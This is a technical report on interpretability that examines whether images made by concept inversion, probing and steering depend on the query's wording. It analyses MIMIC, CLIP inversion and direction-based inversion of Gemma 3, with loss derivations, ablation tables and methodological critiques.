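# When the picture of a concept changes with the question: prompt dependence in concept inversion, probing and steering

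## Concepts, queries and images made by inversion

Concept inversion is a technique in interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained AI models. A model normally computes an output from an input. In concept inversion, a researcher instead chooses an output or internal state that represents an idea, then searches for an image that makes the model produce it. The image is evidence of what the model associates with the idea. The technique is appealing partly because it gives people a picture to look at, when nobody could read the concept from billions of numerical weights.

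With a model that works in language, the researcher first has to put the concept into words, and can do so in more than one way. *MIMIC* (Jain and Stergiou, 2025) produced a different image of a dock for each of three wordings: a multiple-choice question with "dock" as one option, a question about whether the image showed a dock or something else, and a sentence about a scene.

Suppose the three images had nothing in common, and showed a wooden pier, a row of cranes and a patch of rippled water. The difference could mean that the model has no single idea of a dock, only reactions to particular questions, or it could come from something else, such as the random pixels from which each search began. The first explanation would matter well beyond pictures, because much interpretability work assumes that a concept located with one prompt is the same one the model uses under another. Now suppose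 the images agreed. The agreement could come from the model's representation of docks, or from the settings that all three runs shared, since these favour some kinds of image whatever the question. Either result needs a control before it supports a conclusion about the model.

In this report, a concept is what a word or phrase such as "dock" stands for, treated as something a model might represent. A query is the text a researcher uses to elicit a concept from a model, whether a question, a sentence or a drawing request. A template is a query with a slot for different concept names, so the three dock questions are three templates with "dock" in the slot.

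### Inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text together as input and produces text. The common design connects an image encoder to a language model through a small adapter.

The language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has 34. Each layer recomputes the list for every token using the lists of the tokens before it, so the numbers for "dock" depend on whether "harbour" or "laptop" came earlier in the sentence. A hidden state is the list for one token at one layer. The model uses the hidden state at the end of the stack to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one as the next token, and repeats the process.

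For an image, the encoder first divides the picture into small squares called patches. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, gives the example of 16-by-16-pixel patches, which divide a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers that also reflects the rest of the image, and the adapter converts each list to fit the language model's embedding space. The language model then processes the converted patches alongside the question, which *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes as "exactly as if they were token embeddings". Every step is differentiable, which is useful for inversion because a researcher can calculate how a slight change in any pixel would alter any value computed later, such as the probability of the answer "dock" or a hidden state at layer 10.

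A hidden state is a list of numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of those numbers. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives an example from an image classifier, where adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a direction whose images were black-and-white mosaics. A concept direction is one that researchers take to stand for a concept. They mostly measure how well a hidden state lines up with it using cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths.

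Researchers also use directions without making pictures. A probe is a simple classifier that they train to read a property from hidden states, and a linear probe amounts to a direction plus a threshold. A steering vector is a direction that they add to hidden states to make the model express a concept or behaviour. In all of these uses, it is hard to tell whether the model itself relies on the direction. Olah and colleagues found early on that random directions often gave interpretable images too, though less often than single neurons did, so a recognisable picture is only weak evidence that the model relies on a direction.

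### Climbing towards an image

The standard search is gradient ascent on pixels. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes the basic version.

1. Choose a quantity a(x) that the model computes from an image x and that should become large. It can be the activity of one neuron, the probability of a chosen answer, or the cosine similarity between the image's hidden states and a concept direction. Leave the model's weights alone from here on.
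2. Start from an image x₀ with random pixel values.
3. Run the model on the current image and record a(x).
4. Compute the gradient ∂a/∂x. For every colour value of every pixel, this gives the rate at which a would rise if that value rose slightly.
5. Move all the pixels a small step along the gradient: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂a/∂xₜ, where ε is a step size that the researcher finds by trial.
6. Return to step 3. Stop when a reaches a set level or after a set number of rounds.

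Training a network uses the same calculus, except that training holds the images fixed and changes the weights.

This procedure, run exactly as written, seldom produces a recognisable picture. Nguyen and colleagues show the result for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a classifier with 1,000 categories. It is a field of coloured static, which CaffeNet classified as a bell pepper. The same problem can occur without gradients. In an earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), the same three researchers bred images by random mutation, keeping those that a classifier scored highest. When they mutated pixels independently, the method failed for most categories, and the median confidence after 20,000 generations was about 22 percent. For 45 categories, though, the classifier labelled the resulting static with at least 99 percent confidence. When they retrained digit classifiers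 with such images in a category of their own, the search still found new images that fooled the retrained classifiers.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers, which CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and captions into one shared space, reduces to 512. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) points out that such a mapping sends many images to the same place, including both recognisable pictures and patterns that look like noise. Nothing in a(x) favours the recognisable ones, which explains much of the static. Olah and colleagues also traced part of it to operations that shrink the image between layers and leave a checkerboard in the gradient, though they admitted that they did not fully understand it. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that matching an image to a text produces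 mostly noise in ordinary CLIP models, but clearly recognisable features in versions trained to resist small, deliberate changes to pixels.

The usual remedy is a regulariser, a term R(x) that penalises unnatural images. Step 5 then becomes xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂a/∂xₜ − ε₂ · ∂R/∂xₜ. A common choice for R is total variation, which grows when neighbouring pixels differ. Other methods get a similar effect without a penalty. Some blur the image at every round or shift it at random, so that only patterns that survive the shift can raise a(x). Fort and Whitaker build the image as a sum of layers, with resolutions from a single pixel to the full 224 by 224, and optimise them all together.

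Methods that push the search towards natural images also supply part of the picture. The strongest of them search only among the outputs of a generator that has learned from photographs. This gives the most lifelike results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear what came from the model under study and what came from the generator. A tidy picture of a dock can therefore be worse evidence about the model than a messy one.

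### From class labels to free text

The method predates the models for which wording matters. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced it as "activation maximization" and tested it on small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) applied it to large image classifiers at Google, in work that became known as DeepDream. Starting from random noise, they produced an image of a banana. They also found that one network's images of dumbbells included a weightlifter's arm, perhaps because its training images never showed a dumbbell without one. In all this work the target was a part of the network, such as a classifier's single output for "banana", so the researchers didn't have to choose how to word a request for it.

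CLIP accepts any caption, whereas a classifier has a fixed set of outputs. In *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) searched for images whose embeddings matched text they chose, such as "Panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals". For "A successful student in university", they made 100 images from different random starts, and a second CLIP model classified at least 98 percent of them as showing a man. When they added the word "female", more than 99 percent were classified as showing a woman. The two captions could be seen as queries about the same concept, successful students, or about two different concepts, a question that did not arise with the banana output.

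### Where the wording enters

In current models a query can enter at three places, and it has a different hold on the image at each.

The prompt can be the question that the model answers, as in the dock case. The model receives the question and the unfinished image together, and the search adjusts the pixels to raise the probability of the target word in the answer. The question is part of the input in every round, so changing it changes the gradients that the search follows.

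Another approach uses the text only to compute a concept direction. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, gave Gemma 3 a word such as "Jupiter", read the hidden states at that word, and subtracted an average over 100 other words to obtain the direction. They then searched for an image whose hidden states pointed the same way. The wording can affect the image only through this vector, but different wordings can still produce different vectors. The method they adapted, for example, used the sentence "Tell me about" followed by the word, and read the vector from a position after the end of the sentence. Wybitul and colleagues used single words instead of the older contrasting pairs of sentences because they wanted to keep artefacts of particular prompts out of the direction.

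The query can also be a request to an image generator. Some recent models, called unified models, generate both text and images. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, take the hidden state of a single token from a passage and substitute it for the word "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing". The model's own generator then produces the picture. This involves no search over pixels, so it is not strictly inversion, but it yields the same kind of evidence and raises the same doubt. The picture depends on both the passage that supplied the hidden state and the drawing request around it. The generator has learned to make plausible photographs, so it in effect acts as a very strong regulariser.

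### Four reasons a picture might change

When two wordings give two visibly different docks, at least four explanations are open, and several can be true at once.

Search noise is the simplest reason two images may differ. The search starts from random pixels and its result can depend on them, so the same query may give different images on different runs. Erhan and colleagues checked for this in 2009 by starting from nine random images for each unit, and most starts led to roughly the same pattern.

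Alternatively, the words in the query template besides "dock" may have added content to the image. The word "scene" might bring in sky and water, and a rival option in a multiple-choice question might push the image away from features typical of that option. The image could then show a dock plus something else even if the model represents docks identically under every wording.

A third explanation is that the representation itself changes. Hidden states depend on context by design, and they should for a word with several meanings. For example, "dock" should give different pictures after "harbour" and after "laptop". On this account, the image reflects a real shift inside the model, which may be quite orderly, with similar contexts moving the concept in similar ways.

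Finally, there may be no single representation to picture. The model might hold several separate associations that have little in common except the English word, with different queries activating different ones. Olah and colleagues describe the converse case in an image classifier, where one neuron responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. The parts of a network need not match human words one to one. The third explanation gradually becomes this one as contexts pull the hidden states further apart, and the boundary depends on how much the states must share to count as one representation.

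## Inverting a model's answer to a question

The three dock pictures come from MIMIC, a method that Jain and Stergiou published in August 2025 and had substantially revised by April 2026. It gives a vision-language model a question and an image of random noise, then changes the noise until the model answers with a chosen word. The revision used more language models and different measurements and redefined one of the regularisers, so numbers from the two versions are not comparable.

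### The parts of the loss

In the revision, a run starts from a 448-by-448-pixel image of noise and a template such as "What is shown in the image?" with the options "a. tiger" and "b. dog". The tiger is the target, and the dog is a rival concept that Jain and Stergiou call the negative. The basic search increases a(x), while MIMIC reduces a sum of losses, which is the same calculus with the sign reversed.

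The first part is the answer loss, an adapted form of the cross-entropy that language models minimise in training:

L_answer = −Σᵢ 1[target]ᵢ · log p(tokenᵢ | x, q, earlier tokens)

Here x is the image and q is the query. The indicator 1[target]ᵢ equals 1 for the tokens that spell the target and 0 for all other tokens. For a target of one token, the loss is −log p(target | x, q). If the target is "tiger", the loss is 0 when the model gives "tiger" a probability of 1, about 0.7 when the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

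The second part does not involve the language model. Jain and Stergiou take photographs of the target from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, run them through the image encoder, and record the mean μ and variance σ of its activity at each layer l. The statistics loss grows as the synthetic image departs from those values:

L_stats = Σₗ ( ‖μₗ(x) − μₗ(target)‖² + ‖σₗ(x) − σₗ(target)‖² )

The rest are regularisers, which Jain and Stergiou sum into one term, R(x). Two of them are forms of total variation. Another keeps pixel values from growing too large, another evens out colour across patches, and the last suppresses fine-grained noise inside each patch. In the first version, this last regulariser instead matched the image to statistics stored in a separate convolutional network.

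The search minimises γ₁L_answer + γ₂L_stats + R(x), where the γs are weights. Jain and Stergiou chose all the weights with one three-hour automated search and used them in every experiment. Generating one image takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

### What a new question changes

Write c for the target word and η for the step size. One step of the search is then

x_new = x + η · [ γ₁ · ∂ log p(c | x, q)/∂x − γ₂ · ∂L_stats/∂x − ∂R/∂x ]

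The query appears only in the first term. If e stands for the vision tokens, the converted patches that reach the language model, the chain rule splits that term in two:

∂ log p(c | x, q)/∂x = (∂e/∂x)ᵀ · ∂ log p(c | x, q)/∂e

The factor ∂e/∂x comes from the image encoder, which never receives the question. The other factor gives the changes to the vision tokens that would make the answer more likely. It comes from the language model, which processes the question and the image together, so two questions with the same target will generally give different values for it. Even from identical noise, the first step therefore produces two slightly different images, and the later steps start from those images.

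The rival matters too. Suppose the model puts nearly all of its probability on the two options, and let s_c and s_r be the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Writing p for the probability of the target,

∂ log p/∂x = (1 − p) · (∂s_c/∂x − ∂s_r/∂x)

Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. If the choice is between a tiger and a dog, fur and four legs should matter little and stripes a lot. If it is between a tiger and a zebra, the stripes might cancel out, and the search would have more reason to produce a cat's face. The factor 1 − p also weakens the question's influence as the search succeeds. If the score gradients stay the same, the question's effect on the pixels is a fiftieth as strong at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. The statistics loss and the regularisers do not weaken in this way.

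Research on misleading these models supports the general point. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) found that images fitted to a single prompt carry over poorly to other prompts. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) found that images fitted to the answer to one question did worse on differently worded questions.

### Three wordings for a dock

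For the revision, Jain and Stergiou tried three templates on each of three concepts: dock, magnetic compass and obelisk.

- "What is shown in the image? a. [target] or b. [negative]"
- "Does the image show an instance of [target] or [negative]?"
- "The image depicts a scene that corresponds to [target] or [negative]?"

Jain and Stergiou concluded that MIMIC "can robustly visualize the main learned features", citing the water reflections in the dock images and the dial plate in the compass images. Their evidence is a figure, which readers have to judge by eye. They report no measure of similarity between the templates' images, so the differences between templates can't be compared with the ordinary variation between random starts.

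The templates are also similar to one another. Each contains the target word and a rival, and the model has to choose between them. A query that didn't mention docks, such as a request to name the place in the picture, would have been a harder test because the model could not have answered by repeating a word from the prompt.

### Agreement that the method could supply

The dock runs shared a target word, and in all of them the search also pulled the encoder's activity towards the same fixed set of values, which came from photographs of docks. Those photographs presumably contain a good deal of water, so the three pictures could all show water reflections even if the answer loss contributed nothing. The figure would probably look much the same whether or not the language model represents docks in a stable way.

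A toy calculation shows how strong the effect can be. It reduces the image to one number x, the amount of water in it, from 0 to 1. The question pulls on x with a constant strength g, and the fixed terms hold x near 0.5 with a penalty of (k/2)(x − 0.5)². With γ₁ = 1, the search settles where the two balance, at x = 0.5 + g/k. If k is 20, two questions that pull in opposite directions, g = 1 and g = −1, give water levels of 0.55 and 0.45, and most people would call the two images the same picture. If k is 2, the levels are 1 and 0. The model and both questions are the same in each case, and only k, the stiffness of the prior, differs.

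Jain and Stergiou's ablations, which compare partial versions of the objective, are a better guide to the strength of MIMIC's prior than the loss weights are. The strength can't be determined from the weights because the losses naturally differ in scale.

The first version inverted LLaVA-1.5, which joins a CLIP image encoder to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and measured accuracy as the share of images for which a classifier's top prediction was the target. With the answer loss alone, accuracy was 0 percent, and the images were noisy and incoherent for every concept. Adding the statistics loss produced tiger stripes and the outline of a goldfish, but only in fragments. Adding the patch regulariser as well raised accuracy to 15.83 percent, and Jain and Stergiou report 41.25 percent for the full objective.

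The revision covered four language models and 1,000 targets. It reported Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images inside a standard classifier, with lower values meaning closer to real photographs. It also reported CLIPScore, a measure of how well an image matches a text according to CLIP. These are the results for the Llama 3 model:

| Objective | FID | CLIPScore |
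|---|---|---|
| Answer loss only | 421.63 | 21.84 |
| Answer loss and statistics loss | 317.45 | 26.58 |
| Full objective | 178.42 | 29.43 |

The regularisers account for more than half of the fall in FID, both for this model and for the other three. Some of the improvement is nearly automatic, because FID measures how far the images' feature statistics are from those of real photographs, and the statistics loss penalises a very similar difference in another network.

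Both ablations start from the answer loss and add the other parts. Neither removes the answer loss and keeps the rest, which would show how much of a dock the fixed terms can produce on their own. The first version includes a similar experiment without a language model. Jain and Stergiou applied the same statistics loss and regularisers to a plain image classifier, with "dog" as the target class. A second classifier's top prediction was correct for 53 percent of a batch of 32 images. A classification loss still guided that search, so the experiment does not isolate the fixed terms, but it shows that, combined with that loss, they can produce recognisable dogs without a question.

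The first version also contains direct evidence that a shared prior makes images look alike. After adding the regulariser based on the convolutional network, Jain and Stergiou noticed that images of different classes tended to have similar colours and textures. A regulariser that can make images of different concepts look alike can surely do the same for images from three wordings of one concept.

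A similar worry applies to the associations that the revision attributes to the models, such as sports jerseys and shorts with a rugby ball, or prairie with a barn. The players' jerseys in MIMIC's images could have come from the ImageNet photographs of rugby balls, whereas the 2015 search that produced a dumbbell with an arm used no photographs of dumbbells. The revision also offers a way to avoid collecting photographs. Jain and Stergiou prompted Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an image generator, for "a photorealistic image of" each target, computed the statistics from its output, and saw no significant drop in quality. This does not remove the difficulty, because the information about what a dock looks like then comes from a second model and still does not vary with the template.

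None of this contradicts Jain and Stergiou's claim, which was about the method. Someone who wants a usable picture of a dock can apparently word the question in any of the three ways. But steady pictures don't imply a steady representation inside the language model.

### Why the answer loss fails alone

Jain and Stergiou suggest that the answer loss produces noise because the image encoder and the language model are only loosely aligned, so little feedback from the text reaches the visual features. If this were the full explanation, changing the question might make little difference simply because the question has little influence on the image.

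An earlier inversion suggests a different cause. In *Referee Can Play*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) searched for images that BLIP-2, another vision-language model, would match to a given caption. They wanted to generate pictures, not interpret the model, which is probably why the MIMIC paper could still describe its method as the first inversion to visualise such a model's concepts. With the text losses alone, the loss for matching image to caption fell to a very low 0.002, but people could not recognise the resulting images. So the text strongly influenced the pixels, but the search could satisfy the text losses with images that meant nothing to a person, as in the older work on fooling classifiers.

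Those matches were fragile. When Liu and colleagues randomly distorted the images by shifting colours, changing the perspective or erasing patches, the average matching loss rose to 5.65. They then searched for images that minimised the average loss over 30 distorted copies, which reduced the loss under distortion to 0.002 and made the pictures more natural.

This remedy is relevant to the template question because random distortions carry no information about docks. Liu and colleagues also searched through a decoder trained on ordinary images, so their method has its own prior, but that prior is the same for every concept. If three templates gave similar docks under such a regulariser, it would be harder to attribute the water to the regulariser.

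### Longer answers and fuller descriptions

Jain and Stergiou also varied the length of the target text. In the revision, they compared the model's predicted answer with the target on standard measures of word overlap, and the scores hardly changed with length. BLEU, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.928 for targets of up to four tokens, 0.945 for up to six and 0.936 for seven or more. These scores measure only the answers, so an image of static that elicited the right words would score just as high.

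The first version is more informative here because it also reports scores for the images. Jain and Stergiou made eight images of a goldfish in each of three settings, with prompts that asked the model to name the object in a set wording. The targets were "It is a goldfish", "The image depicts a goldfish" and "It is an image of a goldfish". The images looked much the same across settings, and the project page cites this consistency as confirmation that the approach is robust. But CLIPScore rose from 24.1 to 28.2 with the longer targets. In all three settings, the model's printed answers also failed to match the target, with "fishfish" in place of "goldfish".

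Jain and Stergiou then kept one prompt, a request to describe the image, and used two full descriptions of a goldfish as targets, one mentioning bulging eyes and delicate fins and the other a round body and fan-shaped fins. Both gave better CLIPScores and classifier accuracy than the short targets, although the model's answers matched the target wording less closely. They concluded that "textual supervision influences inversion more than it appears visually". This conclusion is in tension with the claim of robustness and is probably the better supported of the two.

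It is unclear how much of this is due to wording. In the length test, the prompt and the target changed together, and a fuller description requires more visual detail. Changing the statistics loss also has effects of comparable size. When Jain and Stergiou replaced its squared differences with another measure of distance between distributions, the goldfish CLIPScore rose from 26.91 to 32.09 with the text unchanged.

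### An inversion that varies only the question

One other study that inverts vision-language models changes the question while holding the target fixed, and reports numerical results. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, a privacy study, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.6 to name 530 people from photographs, always with the question "Who is the person in the image?", and then tried to reconstruct the faces from the names. Another AI model judged whether each reconstruction showed the same person as the real photographs, and a face classifier gave a second score.

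| Question used in the inversion | Judged the same person | Right name in classifier's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the person in the image? | 61.01% | 66.16% |
| What is the person's name in the image? | 59.08% | 64.62% |
| Who is the man/woman in the photo? | 59.98% | 64.25% |
| *Standard deviation over three random seeds* | *0.93 points* | *0.13 points* |

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues describe the method as robust to the choice of prompt. That seems fair on the first score, where the wordings differ by at most two points and random seeds alone produce a spread of about one. The second score is less clear, because the question used in training leads by 1.5 to 1.9 points and results barely vary between seeds. That question may therefore have a small real advantage, though three seeds give only a rough idea of the spread.

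Even identical scores for different questions would not show whether the reconstructed face depends on the question, because each score compares a reconstruction only with photographs of the person. Two wordings could both succeed 60 percent of the time but produce quite different faces, or succeed with different people. The search also ran inside a generator trained on portraits, which can produce little except plausible faces. Like MIMIC's, this prior is fixed, but it is tighter.

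The same experiments show that a correct answer from the model guarantees little about the picture. With the better search methods, over 95 percent of the finished images made the model give the target name, but human judges accepted 53 to 61 percent of the reconstructions when comparing them with real photographs, depending on the model and the dataset.

No published work on inverting a vision-language model appears to have measured how much the image itself changes when only the question changes. The method that Wybitul and colleagues introduced in January 2026 leaves the question out of the search.

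## Inverting a concept direction read from text

MIMIC keeps the question in the search at every step. A researcher can instead turn the text into a vector first and then search for an image that matches it, so two wordings that produce the same vector lead to the same search problem. CLIP made this approach easy because its text encoder turns any phrase into a single vector.

### Phrases in CLIP

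For a phrase p, Kazemi and colleagues looked for the image x that maximises

cos( V(A(x)), T(p) ) − R(x)

where V is CLIP's image encoder and T its text encoder. A is a random distortion of position, colour and noise that changes at every step, and R combines total variation with a penalty on large pixel values. The image starts at 64 by 64 pixels and grows to 224 by 224 over 3,400 steps.

The images followed the words of a phrase more closely than its grammar. The picture for the panda scientist combined all the parts of the phrase, but "A big dog chasing a small kitten" produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. CLIP seems to treat a phrase rather like a list of words, so rearranging a query might change the picture much less than adding a word. Adding "male" to "A nurse in the pediatric ward" raised the number of images classified as men from 0 to 100 out of 100. Adding "female" had similarly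 reversed the result for the successful student.

Some images contained things that the prompt had not asked for. In three runs from different random starts, "A beautiful landscape" produced images that a safety checker flagged as not safe for work. Kazemi and colleagues searched a list of 11,913 words for those closest to the phrase in CLIP's space and found words such as "scenic" and "mountains", and nothing objectionable. But the words closest to the finished image included many obscenities, even though the search had matched that image to the phrase.

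The training data probably explains part of this. For one actress's name, the checker flagged 94 of 100 images from OpenAI's CLIP but only 43 from a model of the same design trained on another collection. Kazemi and colleagues add that such associations may not appear when people use CLIP as usual, to compare existing images with text.

### Why classifiers average many templates

When CLIP is used as a classifier, it compares an image's vector with one vector per class name, and the wording around the name affects its accuracy too. A bare name can be ambiguous. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, gives the example of ImageNet, which includes both construction cranes and the birds. Putting the name into "A photo of a {label}" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Combining 80 templates, including "A photo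 of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}", added another 3.5 points.

The usual way to combine K templates is to average their vectors for each class, w̄ = (1/K) Σₖ wₖ. The gain varies. *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2025) reports 66.92 percent with one template and 68.57 percent with 80 for a mid-sized CLIP model. Averaging is still used with newer models. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025), it beat each template used alone for SigLIP 2, and *Clipstral* (2026) still uses the 80 templates from 2021.

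A rough decomposition helps to explain what averaging does. Write the vector for concept c in template q as

e(q, c) = t_q + v_c + i_{q,c}

where t_q is what the template contributes whatever the concept, v_c is what the concept contributes in any template, and i_{q,c} is specific to the combination. A classifier hardly notices t_q, because it adds about the same amount to every class's score. An inversion has no competing classes, so t_q stays in the target. A search for "a photo of a dock" is partly a search for something that looks like a photo. Averaging over templates leaves v_c alone and evens out the other two terms.

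The third term is not negligible. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared bare class names with full templates on eleven datasets. The templates raised average accuracy from 62.12 to 64.00 percent, but CLIP also got 4.93 percent of the images wrong that it had classified correctly from the bare name. On satellite photographs, this rose to 9.79 percent and the templates lowered accuracy. A contribution that was the same for every class could not easily have changed so many answers.

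The effect can be far larger. *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026), a model for the same kind of task, averaged 3.26 percent accuracy on three datasets of dishes, birds and flowers with the datasets' customary templates, such as "food : {}.", and 42.11 percent with templates about photos. A model may still distinguish one dish or bird from another after such a drop, because the template can move the class vectors to the wrong places while the classes remain separate in the space those vectors span. *DEFTS* (2026) projected images into that space and assigned each image to the nearest class average there. Better templates steadily improved CLIP's ordinary accuracy but made little difference to its accuracy on this measure.

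### A learned prompt and its profile of concepts

A template can use learned vectors in place of words. Prompt learning adjusts these vectors to improve classification, but people can't read the result. In *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) tried to translate such prompts back into English with a method called PromptSpLiCE.

They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a large set of image captions, encoded each with CLIP, and expressed the vector for a class as a weighted sum of word vectors. With z̃ for the class vector and C̃ for the matrix of word vectors, all centred and scaled to length one, the weights w solve

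minimise over w ≥ 0: ½‖C̃w − z̃‖² + λ‖w‖₁

The second term pushes most of the weights to zero. Kamiya and colleagues computed this word profile for the prompt "A photo of a {class}" and again after tuning that prompt on 16 images per class. Across eleven datasets, an average of only 1.6 of the ten highest-ranked words stayed in the top ten, and 6.8 fell below rank 100. For the satellite-image class "Annual Crop Land", "defend" and "baseman" replaced "farmland" and "crops". The tuned prompt still raised accuracy on that dataset by 60.3 points, despite its stranger profile.

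The evidence doesn't show that the model's concept of farmland had broken down. The full profiles of the learned prompts contain about 450 words, and Kamiya and colleagues did not measure how much of the vector the top ten account for. They also warn that related words can replace one another in the solution, so part of the turnover may come from the decomposition. Repeating the decomposition on slightly perturbed copies of one vector would show how much. A learned prompt is also a more drastic change than a rewording, since training can give it values that no English sentence produces.

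### From a word to a direction

Wybitul and colleagues extended inversion from CLIP to Gemma 3 to find the layer at which the hidden states for a word and for a picture of the same thing begin to correspond. Gemma 3's language model learned to predict the next token with converted image patches among its inputs, but was never explicitly trained to match pictures with captions.

To get the direction for a word w, they put the word alone into the model's chat format, as though a user had typed it, and recorded the hidden state at the word's own position in layer ℓ. If a word took up several tokens, they averaged over them. They then subtracted a baseline:

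rep(w) = act(w) − b, with b = (1/100) Σ act(w′)

The sum runs over 100 words, from "gondola" to "knowledge", and every quantity is from layer ℓ. The subtraction is necessary because the hidden states of all words share a large common part, which would otherwise dominate the cosine similarities. The choice of baseline words also affects what the direction represents. These 100 words are mostly objects, materials and landscapes, so the direction for "frog" keeps most of what animals have in common. A baseline of 100 animals would remove much of that and leave what distinguishes frogs from other animals.

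An image has a hidden state for each patch, so Wybitul and colleagues had to reduce many vectors to one. They subtracted from each patch vector pᵢ the average patch vector of a plain grey image, which gives p̃ᵢ, and took a weighted sum:

rep(I) = Σᵢ αᵢ p̃ᵢ, with αᵢ proportional to exp( (sᵢ + log gᵢ) / τ )

Here sᵢ is the cosine similarity between p̃ᵢ and rep(w), so patches that already resemble the concept get more weight. The factor gᵢ favours patches near the centre, strongly at first and then less, to encourage a single object. The temperature τ sets how selective the weights are. A patch whose similarity is 0.01 higher gets about seven times the weight at τ = 0.005, but only 2 percent more at τ = 0.5. Wybitul and colleagues used τ = 0.005 at layers 1, 5 and 30 and τ = 0.5 at layers 10 to 25.

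### The multi-resolution search

The search maximises the cosine similarity between rep(I) and rep(w). To avoid static, Wybitul and colleagues used direct ascent synthesis, the method of Fort and Whitaker that builds an image from components of different resolutions. They used 23 components, from 8 by 8 pixels up to the full 448 by 448:

I = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ upscale(Pᵣ) )

Each component Pᵣ is a small image that the program enlarges to full size before adding it to the others. The tanh function keeps every pixel between black and white. With all components at zero, the image is plain grey.

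Some arithmetic suggests why this favours shapes over static. Each number in the 8-by-8 component controls a block of roughly 56 by 56 pixels, or 3,136 in all, and its gradient is the sum of theirs. If every pixel in the block should become brighter, the sum is 3,136 times the gradient of one pixel. If some should become brighter and others darker at random, most of the sum cancels, leaving typically about 56 times the gradient of one pixel. Broad patches of light and dark therefore grow much faster than speckle. This is only an intuition, and Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why the method works so well. They also found that it needs random shifts and added noise, which Wybitul and colleagues kept.

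If the resulting image shows a frog, the frog comes from Gemma, because nothing else in the procedure contains information about frogs. The only prior knowledge used is that pictures tend to have broad shapes and a subject near the middle, whereas MIMIC matches its images to photographs of the target.

### The bare word and "Tell me about"

Wybitul and colleagues adapted their method for computing directions from Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey injected vectors into Claude models to test whether the models could report that something had been added to their hidden states. To compute each vector, Lindsey used the prompt "Tell me about {word}.", read the hidden state at the last position before the reply, and subtracted the same kind of mean. At sufficient strength, the vectors pulled the model's answers towards the word.

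The position changes because information about Jupiter sits mainly at the word "Jupiter" in early layers, where the model has not yet passed it on to later positions. The last position would therefore be a poor place to look at layer 1. Lindsey's injections were most effective about two thirds of the way through the model, where this is less of a problem.

Wybitul and colleagues used single words, not contrasting sentences, to keep artefacts of particular prompts out of the direction. But the subtraction of a mean already removes some of them. If hidden states decompose as the CLIP vectors did above, then

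act(q, w) − mean over w′ = (v_w − v̄) + (i_{q,w} − ī_q)

and t_q has dropped out. Whatever "Tell me about" adds equally to every word cannot influence the picture. Only effects specific to the combination can, for example if the request leads the model to prepare facts about the size of a planet but instructions for baking a cake.

Wybitul and colleagues did not compare images from the two recipes, so the size of those effects in the pictures is unknown. They describe their search as compatible with directions from any source and leave other token positions to future work. The two recipes also succeeded on different tests. One produced recognisable images from Gemma and the other steered Claude, which is little evidence of whether they find the same direction.

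Two categories in the Gemma experiment come close to a comparison of wordings. They contain the same five emotions, once as nouns, such as "anger" and "happiness", and once as descriptions, such as "angry person" and "happy person". In the early layers, the independent model that judged the images recognised 30 to 60 percent of the nouns but only around a quarter of the descriptions. The wording may well have changed the pictures, but "person" adds content of its own and each category had only five concepts. The rates also don't measure how similar the pictures for "anger" and "angry person" were.

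### What the judge recognised

The experiment covered 105 concepts at seven of Gemma's 34 layers. Wybitul and colleagues say the concepts fall into 13 categories, but they list 14. They showed each image to GPT-5 and asked it to guess, in one word, what was in the picture. A smaller model checked whether ten such answers named the right concept.

They asked in two ways. The lenient question named the category, as in "What animal is in the image if you had to guess?", while the strict one asked only what was in the image. At layer 1, the choice of question made a large difference:

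| Category | Recognised with the category named | Recognised without it |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | over 50% | about 45% |
| Seasons | about 70% | almost none |
| Activities | about 50% | about 15% |
| Celebrations | about 30% | almost none |

The main results use the lenient question. Wybitul and colleagues argue that guessing cannot explain them, since most categories have dozens or hundreds of possible answers. This is reasonable for animals and activities, but there are only four seasons, so a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and a patch of orange might be enough to suggest "autumn". The animals are the most convincing case because they barely need the hint. At layers 25 and 30 they were recognised more often without it (35 to 40 percent) than with it (roughly 15 to 25 percent). A hint should not make an animal harder to recognise, so these rates, which are based on ten animals,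 are probably quite noisy.

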